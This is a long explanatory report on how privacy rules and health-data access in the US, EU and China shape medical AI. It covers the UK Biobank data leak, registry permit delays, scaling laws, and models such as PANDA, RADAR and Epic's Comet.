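In April 2026 three sellers offered data from UK Biobank on an Alibaba e-commerce site in China, according to Hallam's *UK* (2026). UK Biobank is a British charity that gives approved scientists access to the health and genetic data of 500,000 volunteers, and one seller advertised data on all of them. A minister told Parliament that three Chinese research institutions had originally downloaded the data legitimately (AFP, *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*, 2026).

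UK Biobank (2026) called the offer a serious breach of its contract with the institutions. The files contained no names, addresses or health service numbers. AFP described them as anonymised, but pseudonymised is more accurate, because UK Biobank still knows who the participants are. Alibaba and the two governments helped remove the listings before anyone bought the data, according to a summary of *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026), an article in *Nature*. UK Biobank suspended access for all researchers, tightened its checks on exported files and banned the institutions involved.

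*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) argues that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. The case supports this, since the institutions had passed the checks and the contract could not physically stop anyone from copying the files. In November Caixin reported that investigators had traced the leak and that UK Biobank would reopen in phases. UK Biobank plans stricter checks on researchers' identities and on how their institutions manage data.

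Biological samples have also left China illegally. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a ring that had smuggled out more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. The ring made more than 30 million yuan. The case shows that large numbers of samples can cross the border despite strict rules. It does not show that foreign developers were collecting Chinese genomes, because smugglers have often sent such samples abroad for fetal sex tests, which China bans.

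### Is access one-way?

Schuerger and colleagues argued in 2024 that Chinese researchers could use public databases from around the world, while "the world cannot access China's data". Their example was GenBank, an American database of genetic sequences that anyone can download and reuse. If they were right, Chinese developers would have both their own patients' data and the public data of other countries.

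In 2024 Chinese organizations could generally get foreign biomedical data more easily than foreigners could get Chinese data. A Chinese institution could download GenBank and apply for NIH's controlled-access data and UK Biobank data, and a Chinese company could buy de-identified American records. Foreigners had no comparable access in China, where they needed a Chinese partner and often official permission.

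But "cannot" was too strong even then. The CAC had approved the Amsterdam study the year before. Oxford University and Chinese partners run the China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 Chinese adults. It accepts applications from scientists abroad, although Chinese rules limit what genetic data it can share. Official licensing records for 2021 to 2024 show that American multinationals were the main foreign partners in Chinese genomic projects.

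GenBank is also a poor guide to medical AI. It holds genetic sequences from all kinds of organisms, rarely with a patient's medical history, and would be no use for training a nodule detector.

The American measures of 2025 ended the most valuable forms of Chinese access, which were bulk purchases of hospital data and use of NIH's detailed genetic collections. They could not recover copies that Chinese institutions already had. They also do not apply to foreign collections such as UK Biobank, which Chinese researchers could still use a year later, until the leak.

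Chinese companies can also collect data abroad. The genetics company BGI has sold a prenatal test in at least 52 countries, and 8.4 million women had taken it by 2021. Nye and Sun cite a Reuters investigation that found genetic data from more than 500 women outside China in the China National GeneBank, a state collection that BGI operates. BGI denied giving data from the test to the authorities for national security or defence. The known cases are a tiny share of the 8.4 million, and local privacy laws limit what BGI can send to China, so the test is weak evidence of a large flow of foreign genomes into the country.

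GenBank and many public collections of scans remain open to everyone. Xie and colleagues used 73 public datasets for Alibaba's CT model, but an American team could have downloaded the same files. Open data give China an advantage only if other countries publish much more than China does, and even then the advantage comes from the data China keeps closed.

For chest scans, Chinese and American developers are now in fairly similar positions. Both can use the same public scans, along with whatever scans hospitals in their own country will give them (in China) or sell them (in the US).

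## How much usable data each system yields

The data a developer can get is often very different from the data it may legally use. Contracts prevent outside companies from accessing the largest pool of American records, while the Nordic countries have some of the world's most complete records under stricter law. China has by far the most patients, but there is little public evidence that its developers can use large pools of linked records.

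### The largest collections

The totals below are hard to compare because one person may have a single clinic visit on file and another may have a lifetime of hospital care.

| Collection | People | Main contents | Years covered | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos (US) | 310 million | Diagnoses, drugs, test results, visits | Published analyses go back to at least 2017 | Epic and the hospitals that contribute records |
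| Truveta (US) | 130–140 million | Records, doctors' notes, images | At least 5 years of history; insurance claims from 2016 | Customers that license the data, and member hospitals |
| All of Us (US) | 747,000 | Genomes, health records, surveys | Enrolment since 2018 | Registered researchers, free of charge |
| Danish registries | Whole population, about 6 million | Hospital visits, prescriptions, social data | Hospital admissions since 1977 | Researchers at approved institutions |
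| Finnish registries | Whole population, about 5.6 million | Hospital visits, prescriptions, social data | Hospital stays since 1969 | Researchers with a permit |
| French national database | Almost the whole population, about 68 million | Insurance claims, hospital stays, causes of death | Since 2006 | Public bodies and companies with a project in the public interest |
| China National GeneBank | More than 10 million samples, not all human | Genetic samples and data | Opened in 2016 | Mainly researchers in China |
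| Yinzhou health platform (China) | More than 1 million | Linked records from one district | Since 2009 | University teams working with local partners |
| Beijing AI Data Training Base | No published figure | More than 100 datasets from all fields | No published figure | AI developers |

### The American collections

Cosmos covers 2,334 hospitals and 51,900 clinics, according to Epic's *Cosmos* page. Its 310 million patients equal about nine-tenths of the US population, though the total presumably includes people who have died. Epic's *About Cosmos*, which has a slightly older count, lists 9.8 billion face-to-face visits for 304 million patients, or about 32 per patient.

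An outside developer can't buy access to Cosmos. Under Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), users may not download or copy the data, or use them for research mainly for commercial gain. A hospital can let in another company only if Cosmos's governing council recommends it and both Epic and most member organisations agree. Epic may use the data to improve its own software, and has trained a prediction model on them.

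HIPAA only partly explains why Cosmos data is not sold. The hospitals send their records as limited data sets, which HIPAA bars them from selling. But users see only fully de-identified data, according to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*. Epic and the hospitals have chosen not to sell that data, although HIPAA would allow it.

Truveta is a better source for the company that wants 500,000 chest scans. It advertises more than 100 million imaging studies and 7 billion clinical notes, linked to patients' records, and offers the images for AI development. The 500,000 scans would be 0.5% of those studies, although Truveta does not specify how many are chest CTs. These figures come from Truveta, which sells the data. *From fragmented records to living evidence* (Burkhardt, Blach and colleagues, 2026), the fullest description of the collection, was also written by Truveta employees.

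All of Us, a federal research programme, is much smaller but includes genomes, and its participants volunteered. NIH (2026) counts more than 535,000 genomes and nearly 482,000 health records in the June 2026 release, so at least 53,000 of the genomes have no health record attached. Access is free, but a researcher's institution must first sign an agreement with the programme.

### The European registries

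Denmark and Finland give every resident a personal identity number and provide most hospital care publicly, so their registries can track the same person across hospitals for decades. Suokas, Gutvilig and colleagues note in *Enhancing the accuracy of register‐based metrics* that Finnish registry studies do not require informed consent. The registries consist mostly of codes for diagnoses and treatments. The company could use them to find out which patients later had lung cancer, but it would still have to get the scans from hospitals.

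*User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to run the same study of heart disease and stroke in Denmark, Finland, France and Norway. When the project started in 2022, researchers could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Some teams waited 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis. The French team had asked for the whole population's data but had to settle for a random sample of 12 million people, which is still twice the population of Denmark.

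Findata, Finland's permit authority, has since become faster. It made 340 decisions in 2024, in a median of 82 days, according to Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). But more than half were amendments to existing permits, so a new applicant may wait longer. The median also excludes the time it takes to deliver the data.

In France the main delay came from a dispute over hosting. The Health Data Hub, the public body that helps projects use the national database, chose Microsoft to host its platform in 2019. According to PYMNTS, CNIL declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full database because the data might become subject to US law. An official report on the government site Vie publique described the dispute as a real or supposed obstacle to faster access.

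The French company Scaleway is now replacing Microsoft, and the Hub hopes to have its own copy of the database by early 2027. The Hub's director told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that the copy still required a security audit and CNIL's authorisation. The number of projects has grown anyway. Health Data Hub's *Bilan 2024 et Programme de travail 2025* (2025) counted 158, with companies leading 28% of them, and the next annual report counted 233 (Health Data Hub, 2026).

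### What is known about China

Schuerger and colleagues report that the China National GeneBank contains more than 10 million samples, which researchers in China can use to develop medical AI. The bank also stores material from animals, plants and microbes, so the total is not a count of patients.

Beijing's AI Data Training Base holds 150 petabytes of data from all fields, but there is no public list of its health data. It could hold millions of CT scans or none, because even a large collection would be a small share of the data. An uncompressed CT slice takes up about half a megabyte, so 500,000 scans of 300 slices each would need about 75 terabytes, or 0.05% of the total.

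Regional platforms collect records from the hospitals and clinics of one city or district. The platform in Yinzhou, a district of Ningbo, is among the best known to foreign scientists because Peking University researchers have used it to study heart disease. It shows that China can link records well locally, but it covers far fewer people than Finland's registries.

Chinese accounts suggest that most hospitals still keep their data separate. In an interview for China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), Zhang Qi, an associate dean at the University of International Business and Economics, listed the lack of unified data standards among the biggest constraints on medical AI, along with the cost of labelling and storage and concerns about privacy, which she said can, together with security worries, make hospitals reluctant to share. This is one expert's opinion, without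 figures, but it appeared in a state newspaper, in an article otherwise enthusiastic about medical AI. The same article describes large hospitals in Shanghai and Chengdu that have developed their own models, which a hospital can do without sharing its records.

The Atlantic Council finds that China's AI plans are increasing the pressure to integrate health data, which suggests that integration is far from complete. Consent rules can make integration harder, because a project that uses both genomes and medical records may need separate consents for the clinical study, the sensitive personal information and the genetic data.

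### Obstacles other than privacy law

Hospitals and software companies often have commercial reasons to keep data to themselves. In September 2024, Particle Health, a New York start-up that exchanges health data, sued Epic, whose software manages the records of thousands of hospitals, alleging that Epic used its market power to block Particle from data-sharing networks. Epic denies all the allegations, according to *17 Epic updates in 30 days* in Becker's Hospital Review. The case is about exchanging records, not training AI.

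In Europe the data holders are often public bodies, and the problem is their number. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* describes Dutch researchers who apply to several committees in turn, pay different fees to each data holder and often wait many months. Some Dutch registries also expect researchers to hire a third party to replace names with codes.

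Incompatible formats are a problem everywhere. All four countries in Forster and colleagues' study used the same international list of disease codes, but doctors applied the codes differently, and analysts needed expert help to tell these differences from errors. In two countries, the teams had to have data extracted again after quality checks revealed problems.

In the US, Truveta uses its own language model to convert its members' records to standard terms. The US does not yet have a public repository of such data, but *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), from HHS's planning office, ASPE, proposes a design for one. It recommends common data models, standard vocabularies and audits at least once a year.

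A large archive can be misleading if it lacks follow-up records. Suppose the 63-year-old woman has her scan at one American hospital and her biopsy at another. The first hospital's archive would contain no sign that her nodule was cancer, and a model trained on it could learn the wrong answer. Cosmos and Truveta both reduce this problem, Cosmos by joining a patient's records across health systems that use Epic and Truveta by adding insurance claims.

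Patients can still be hard to follow over time in linked data. *Socioeconomic factors associated with chlamydia and gonorrhea positivity in the United States* reports that Truveta gave the same person a new code at each update, so users at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to save everything they needed before each update. In China, patients can often go straight to a large hospital in another city, which can leave their records split between hospitals.

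Labelling data costs money under any privacy law. If a radiologist spent five minutes on each scan, labelling 500,000 scans would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Lower wages may make this cheaper in China, but that advantage would not come from its privacy rules.

Budgets also limit what public collections can offer. All of Us has lost 72% of its budget since 2023, and one of its main funding streams was due to expire at the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026). In Europe, Forster and colleagues ran short of computing power inside the secure processing environments, especially when training models. Getting more computing power was slow, so they worked with subsets of the data.

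### The 500,000 scans compared

Only the European permit system will have legal time limits for the whole process, so the waiting times for the other two systems are rough estimates.

| | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | De-identification, then a sale or licence | National rules in 2026; a permit from a health data access body from 2029 | Anonymisation and ethics review |
| Patients' consent | Not needed | Depends on the country in 2026; patients can opt out from 2029 | Needed unless the scans are anonymised, and ethics committees may still look for an earlier signed form |
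| Likely waiting time | Short if a broker already has the scans; probably months if the company must negotiate with three hospitals | Often about a year in 2026; 8 to 14 months or more from 2029 | Up to 30 days for each ethics review, plus an unknown time to negotiate and prepare the scans |
| Main obstacle | Hospitals can refuse or ask a high price | Delay, and doubt about whether the trained model can leave the secure environment | No official standard for anonymisation, and hospitals' reluctance to share |

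The American company has the best chance of getting the scans soon and keeping them. A Chinese company with three willing hospitals might be just as quick, but it would take on more legal risk.

### Do looser rules yield more data?

Looser rules appear to yield more usable data, to the benefit of the US. The US is the best evidence for this link because it has the loosest rules on coded records of the three systems, the largest documented collections, and a market in which developers can license scans.

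Finland comes closest to a real test, because the same hospitals worked under two sets of rules. The 2019 law that created Findata was meant to make secondary use of health data easier, but it also added detailed requirements on paperwork, data processing and secure computing. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark et al., 2024) counted new permits for registry studies at four university hospitals. On the earlier trend, there would have been about 587 in 2023. The hospitals approved 234, and Findata's permits added the equivalent of about 77, for a total 46.9% below the trend. The GDPR had produced no clear drop in 2018.

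The estimate has weaknesses. The law came at about the same time as the pandemic, and researchers may have responded to the extra work by making fewer but larger applications. The estimate also comes mostly from doctors whose own research the law affects. Still, permits for other kinds of medical research did not fall over the same period, and Brück and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 430 doctors in which 42% said problems with the new process had kept them from starting a study.

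Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, sees the same problem. Its *Fragmented health data and expertise must be unified* (2026) blames separate data stores and rigid permit procedures for keeping health data from AI developers. According to Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a reform of the law lets applicants who need data from several public bodies apply to each of them instead of going through Findata.

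Administrative procedures can considerably reduce the supply of data, even where patients' consent isn't required. But differences in supply between countries depend at least as much on how they organise health care. Denmark's registries are more complete than any dataset an American broker can sell, because Denmark has recorded everyone's hospital care under one identity number for decades.

The claim that looser rules give Chinese developers more usable data remains unproven. Chinese law on coded scans is stricter than American law, and the known Chinese collections are smaller or less well documented. But most private deals between companies and hospitals are not public, and Infervision obtained a million scans through such deals before the PIPL. So Chinese developers may well have more data than the public record suggests. If they do, the more likely reasons are the size of the hospitals,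 official encouragement and light enforcement. Only light enforcement fits the argument that China's advantage comes from loose privacy rules.

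## How much more data improve a medical model

More data usually make a medical model better, but each additional scan tends to help less than the one before. Good labels and varied patients can matter more than the number of scans. Alibaba trained PANDA, which finds pancreatic cancer on ordinary CT scans, on scans from only 3,208 patients.

### The scaling formula

Researchers often describe the effect of more training data with a power law:

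error = floor + a × N^(−b)

- *Error* measures how wrong the model is on patients it has not seen before.
- *Floor* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, for example because some tumours don't show up on a scan.
- *N* is the number of training examples, such as scans or patients.
- *a* sets the size of the reducible error, which is the part that more data can remove.
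- *b* sets how quickly the reducible error shrinks as N grows.

The formula comes from research on language models. Developers of those models get the most out of extra data if they enlarge the model in proportion, as *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) explains. Medical researchers have since adapted the formula. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) uses 1 − AUC as the error. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

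Suppose b is 0.3. Doubling the data leaves 2^(−0.3), or about 81%, of the reducible error, and ten times the data leaves about half. If a nodule detector trained on 50,000 scans has an error of 15%, and the floor is 5%, then training on 500,000 scans would cut the error by five percentage points, to 10%, and training on 5 million would cut it by another two and a half, to 7.5%.

The value of b varies between tasks, and it makes a large difference:

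| Amount of data | Reducible error left if b = 0.1 | If b = 0.3 | If b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 93% | 81% | 71% |
| 4 times | 87% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 times | 79% | 50% | 32% |
| 100 times | 63% | 25% | 10% |

China has about four times as many people as the US. If developers in each country could use the same share of its patient records, and b were 0.3, the Chinese models would have about a third less reducible error than the American ones. This advantage would come from China's larger population, not its privacy law, and it would disappear if American developers could use four times as large a share of their country's records as Chinese developers could of theirs.

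### Rare diseases need large populations

The total number of patients can be misleading when a disease is rare. Pancreatic cancer affects about 13 in every 100,000 adults. If this is the number of new cases each year, a million adults would have about 130 cases a year, and Finland, with 5.6 million people, would have at most about 730.

Early cases, which a screening model most needs, are rarer still. More than 80% of Chinese patients with pancreatic cancer already have late-stage disease at diagnosis, according to Xia (2026), in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*. At that rate, a million adults would provide fewer than 26 early cases a year. A developer can get more early cases by working with a specialist hospital that attracts patients from a wide area, or by combining cases from many hospitals. Large countries have an advantage in both, as do countries whose hospitals can easily share records.

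### Epic's models of patient histories

The largest published experiments with patient records come from Epic. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained and tested three models, called Comet, on 115 billion medical events from the histories of 118 million patients in Epic's Cosmos collection.

Comet works much like a language model. Software turns each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and the time between them, and the model learns to predict the next code. To estimate a patient's risk, it generates many possible continuations of the patient's record. If 12 of 60 simulated futures for the 63-year-old woman include a hospital stay, her estimated risk is 20%.

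Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with single-purpose models on 78 tasks, and the largest Comet model matched or beat them on most. Its AUC for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best single-purpose model. But it did worse on every diagnosis task for patients with high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why. When it predicted first-time cases of six diseases, it had a higher AUC for only one, although it did better on all six by a measure that suits rare outcomes.

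Performance improved steadily from the smallest Comet model to the largest. This is good evidence that scale helps, but weaker evidence that data from more patients helps. The largest model had about 16 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the smallest, and during training it processed 1.7 trillion tokens, the units of code that represent events. The training set contained only about 136 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through the same patient histories about 12 times. Much of the improvement could have come from a bigger model and more computing.

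Two studies differ on how best to use extra computing power. Waxler and colleagues' results imply that a developer with ten times as much should make both the model and its training data about 3.3 times larger. The exponents in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) imply a model 2.2 times larger and 4.9 times as much data. If the second result is right, the supply of records would limit training sooner.

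Epic's next model shows how much developers can gain by means other than adding patients. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 191 million patients, including 49 million children, whom the earlier models had left out. The new model has about four times as many parameters as the largest Comet and used 2.2 times as much computing, but it trained on 56% fewer tokens because the team made training more efficient.

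The results on adults were uneven. The AUC for predicting a return to hospital rose from 0.772 to 0.799, but the average error in predicting the length of a hospital stay fell only from 2.85 to 2.77 days. Predictions of new diseases changed little, and those for asthma got slightly worse. Predictions of laboratory results improved most, with the average error falling by 18–46%. The earlier model sorted each type of result into 10 bands, which could put a mildly high value and a dangerous one in the same band. The new model uses 30, with more detail at the extremes. Nagarathnam and colleagues think the finer bands helped, though they changed too many other things to be sure.

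Epic tested both generations of models on patients from the same collection as the training data, but whose own records it had kept out of training. This fairly tests whether the models had memorised their training data, but it is not external validation. Nagarathnam and colleagues want hospitals to check the model on their own patients before using it in routine care.

### Delphi-2M: one model for a thousand diseases

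Delphi-2M used data from about 300 times fewer people than Comet. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers. The model uses a person's past diagnoses, age, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to estimate which of more than 1,000 diseases will come next and when.

The team confirmed that more data improved performance and found that the amount of data limited how large a model was worth building. For UK Biobank, the best models had around 2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Delphi-2M was about as accurate as existing risk scores for heart disease and dementia, and more accurate than those for death. For diabetes, however, it did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that measures average blood sugar, so one well-chosen measurement can be more useful than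 a very large number of extra diagnosis codes.

Delphi-2M also learned patterns in its data that have little to do with disease. UK Biobank has hospital records for only some volunteers. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates ten times higher on average in people who already had another hospital record. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of it to missing records. Adding more volunteers with the same gaps in their records would not fix this.

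Delphi-2M is also evidence that a developer can build a strong model with data from people who consented to research. Half a million volunteers were enough for a model that covers most common diseases. However, they were richer, better educated and more often white than the British population, and UK Biobank recruited most of them between the ages of 40 and 70.

### PANDA: 3,208 patients from one hospital

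*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes PANDA, a deep learning model trained to find pancreatic tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye. Doctors normally inject the dye to make these tumours visible and had long thought it impossible to detect the cancer reliably without it.

All the training patients came from one specialist hospital in Shanghai. They included 1,431 people with the main type of pancreatic cancer, about as many cases as 11 million adults would have in a year at the rate above. The hospital treated them in less than six years.

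The labels were unusually good. Pathologists had confirmed every tumour and other lesion after surgery, and doctors had followed the healthy patients for two years to confirm they had no pancreatic disease. A radiologist outlined the lesions on scans taken with dye, and software transferred the outlines to the same patients' plain scans. PANDA could therefore learn from faint differences that a radiologist would probably miss on a plain scan.

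In a test on 291 patients, PANDA's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it found, was 34.1 percentage points higher than the average of 33 doctors who read the same plain scans. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the cancer whom it cleared, was 6.3 points higher. Cao and colleagues then tested it on 5,337 patients at nine other hospitals in mainland China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic. It found 93.3% of lesions and cleared 98.8% of healthy patients.

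PANDA did less well on everyday patients. Among 16,420 consecutive patients in Shanghai, it found 84.6% of all pancreatic lesions, though it still found 95.5% of the 44 cancers. Most of the lesions it missed were harmless cysts. Retraining it on its mistakes then cut false alarms by more than 80% in a further 4,110 patients.

Cao and colleagues expected even a specificity of 99.9% to produce about 100 false alarms for every 11 cancers in the general population. They considered this acceptable because mammograms produce more false alarms for each cancer they find.

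PANDA shows that a few thousand very well-labelled patients can be enough to train a useful model of one disease. More patients still improved the results on every task when the team varied the size of the training set, and most of all on the hardest ones. Ethics boards at all the participating hospitals, including the one in Prague, waived the requirement for patients' consent, so the study did not depend on a peculiarity of Chinese law.

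PANDA has since moved into clinical use, in a trial that began at a hospital in Ningbo in November 2024. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* reported that PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 scans and found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them early. By early August 2026 it had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 cancers, 43 of them early, according to Xia. The last 60,000 scans are unlikely to have contained 60 of the cancers, so the two counts probably use different rules.

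Xia also reports a trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group were alive after a year, compared with 49% in the control group. This difference is hard to interpret without the full results. Finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time from diagnosis to death, even if the patient dies on the same date as they would have without screening. A better test would compare deaths from pancreatic cancer among everyone offered screening and everyone not offered it.

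In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave PANDA its "breakthrough device" designation, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Academy's Cancer Detector*. The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not approval to sell the product. PANDA has caused some unnecessary follow-up tests in Chinese hospitals, according to OECD's *AI System PANDA Enables Early Detection of Pancreatic Cancer in China* (2026).

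### The imaging models of 2026

RADAR, which Alibaba and Zhejiang University's First Affiliated Hospital published in *Science* in September 2026, is the strongest case for very large collections of scans. It recognises 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to the developers' summary, *RADAR*, it was trained on more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced CT scans, more than 100 times the number of patients whose scans were used to train PANDA.

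RADAR learned from the reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care, so nobody labelled those scans by hand. It first locates each organ and then links that part of the image to the sentences about it, so that a remark about the liver isn't linked to the pancreas. On nearly 40,000 examinations its average AUC was 0.913, according to The Paper's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). It did better than 23 of 26 radiologists on scans of 300 patients. Radiologists who used it found about 10% more of the disease and took 30.7% less time per case.

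According to Alibaba, a model for one disease usually takes two years to train and depends heavily on manual labelling. At that rate, building RADAR with PANDA's method, one model for each of 146 conditions, would have taken nearly 300 years of project time. Large archives that include reports are therefore most valuable to developers who want one model for many diseases.

But Stanford's Merlin, which also reads abdominal CT scans, was trained on only about 15,000 of them, according to *One AI Model, 750 Tasks* (2026). It outperformed more specialised tools in six categories of task. Merlin and RADAR have different tasks and tests, so we can't tell from their published scores how much RADAR gained from having more than 25 times as many scans.

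Alibaba is also still building models for single diseases. In September 2026 it announced EAGLE, which detects oesophageal cancer on plain chest scans. Its developers took the labels from endoscopy reports and from the positions of tumours on contrast-enhanced scans, according to ifeng Tech's *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型* (2026). EAGLE found 90% of the cancers but only 52.5% of precancerous growths. Its specificity was 99.2%, or about eight false alarms per 1,000 healthy people, compared with one for the improved PANDA.

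### What a bigger archive cannot fix

More data reduces the effect of random labelling errors, but not of systematic ones. If radiologists occasionally mark the wrong nodule at random, their mistakes partly cancel out over 500,000 scans. But if a hospital records "no cancer" for every patient whose cancer another hospital diagnosed, ten times as many scans would contain ten times as many wrong labels, and the model would learn the hospital's referral patterns along with the disease. Such errors raise the floor in the scaling formula, which is the error that remains however much data is added.

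Developers also have to keep models from learning shortcuts. In many hospitals, patients with suspected pancreatic cancer drink water before a scan to make the organs easier to see. If the healthy patients in a training set hadn't, a model could score well by detecting water in the stomach, then fail at a hospital where everyone drinks it. To reduce this risk, Cao and colleagues chose cancer patients and healthy patients whose scans were similar in method, slice thickness and use of water.

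Variety can help more than volume for the same reason. A model trained on scans from one make of scanner is less likely to learn to distinguish image features that come from the machine from those that come from the patient. That may be partly why, in tests by Xie and colleagues, Alibaba's general CT model lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar collections than specialist networks did. For the company in our example, 50,000 scans from each of ten hospitals would probably be more useful than 500,000 from one.

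More data can also fail to help if the developer chooses the wrong model. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* cites a comparison in which electrocardiogram models with only a few million parameters matched or beat much larger ones.

### Models that cross borders

If models trained in one country worked badly in others, China's large population would help Chinese developers mainly at home. The evidence so far suggests that some models work fairly well abroad, but very little of it concerns models trained in China and used in the US, or the reverse.

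In one of the most demanding tests, Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M, without retraining, to 1.93 million people in Danish registries. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later records from UK Biobank. The Danish data had no information on smoking, drinking or weight, so the small drop is encouraging. But neither score is high, and Britain and Denmark are both rich European countries with public health care.

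The team also had to translate Danish diagnoses from before 1995 into newer codes and remove diagnoses that did not appear in the British data. Epic's models would be harder to use abroad, because they use American procedure codes and are trained on American patterns of care. A Chinese hospital would have to convert its records first, and the model might still rely on tests that Chinese doctors seldom order.

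Scans from one country are easier to use in another than medical records are. In 2020, a Google-led team (McKinney et al.) reported in *Nature* that a breast-cancer model trained only on British mammograms also worked on American ones. Compared with the original American readings, its false-positive rate was 3.5 percentage points lower and its false-negative rate was 8.1 points lower.

PANDA's test in Prague is the best documented case of a medical model moving from China to Europe. Cao and colleagues think it performed well there partly because scans without dye vary less between hospitals than scans with dye. But they acknowledge that they had little data from outside East Asia and call for more international tests. EAGLE's developers tested it on more than 80,000 cases in three countries, according to SB News' *AI model for oesophageal cancer screening developed in China*.

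Yee reports in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* that Merlin performed consistently on more than 44,000 scans from outside its training set. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead put reports from different hospitals into a common form before training a model to write CT reports, then used the model at other hospitals without retraining it.

Developers can also adapt a model with a modest amount of local data, as Infervision did with American scans. RADAR's developers have released its weights, so a hospital in Boston or Berlin can start from a model trained on 400,000 Chinese scans and adjust it to its own patients. They also released a version trained from scratch on Stanford's scans. When companies share models this way, foreigners also get much of the benefit of a large national archive.

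### The objection from general language models

General language models may make the competition for patient data less important. These models learn mostly from text such as websites, books and scientific papers, and they have become very good at diagnosis.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best-known example. It coordinates several language models to act like a panel of doctors, who ask questions, order tests and discuss the results before agreeing on a diagnosis. In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it had solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the share that experienced doctors solved. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who worked alone and could not look anything up, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* noted. The test also used curated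 case records, so the system never questioned a real patient.

A test on ordinary emergency records supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of actual patients at several stages of their care. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

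These results seriously weaken the claim that leading in medical AI requires a huge private archive of patient data. A general model may already be the best tool for a doctor who wants a second opinion on a confusing set of symptoms, and a company can build one without negotiating with any hospital. Patient data still matter for testing such a model, but a few hundred good cases may be enough.

The objection is much weaker for images. MAI-DxO can reason well from a report that describes a mass in the pancreas, but a radiologist or another model has to find the mass first. No textbook describes the faint differences that PANDA uses, because radiologists could not see them. A model can learn them only from scans of patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed.

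Risk prediction also needs patients' histories. A language model may learn from published studies that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but a precise estimate for someone with an unusual combination of illnesses requires records of what happened to similar people, because published averages are often too coarse.

Genomics probably needs the largest populations. If one person in 10,000 carries a particular variant, a collection of 535,000 genomes, the size of All of Us, would contain about 54 carriers. If 10% of them developed a disease, researchers would have only five or six cases to judge whether the variant caused it. They would need many more genomes, linked to medical records, to be confident.

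Better language models could make hospital archives more valuable. Developers can use these models to extract diagnoses from millions of old radiology reports, a job that would otherwise take specialists years. A hospital's collection of 500,000 unlabelled scans, each with a report, is therefore much more useful than it would have been in 2019.

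## Whether looser rules have produced faster development

China has registered far more trials of medical AI than the US, while American regulators have authorised far more AI devices. Neither lead is strong evidence about the effect of privacy law, because the counts also depend on each country's rules for testing and approving devices. The best causal research finds that access to data helps companies release more products, but it compares facial recognition companies that were all subject to the same privacy law.

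### Measures of a lead

| Measure | China | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers on medical AI, 2021 | Slightly fewer than the US | Slightly more than China | Not counted |
| Registered AI trials, 2011 to June 2025 | 238 | 57 | 42 in Germany, 17 in Spain |
| AI devices authorised by mid-2025 | 154 | 1,247 | No official total |
| Devices on the American AI list, by maker's home country | 85 | 685 | At least 158 |
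| Devices on the Australian AI list, by maker's home country | 11 | 36 | At least 18 |

The count of papers comes from Schuerger and colleagues, who searched for medical and AI keywords. They warn that the count does not measure the papers' quality. The collection they searched was mostly in English, so the count probably missed some Chinese work.

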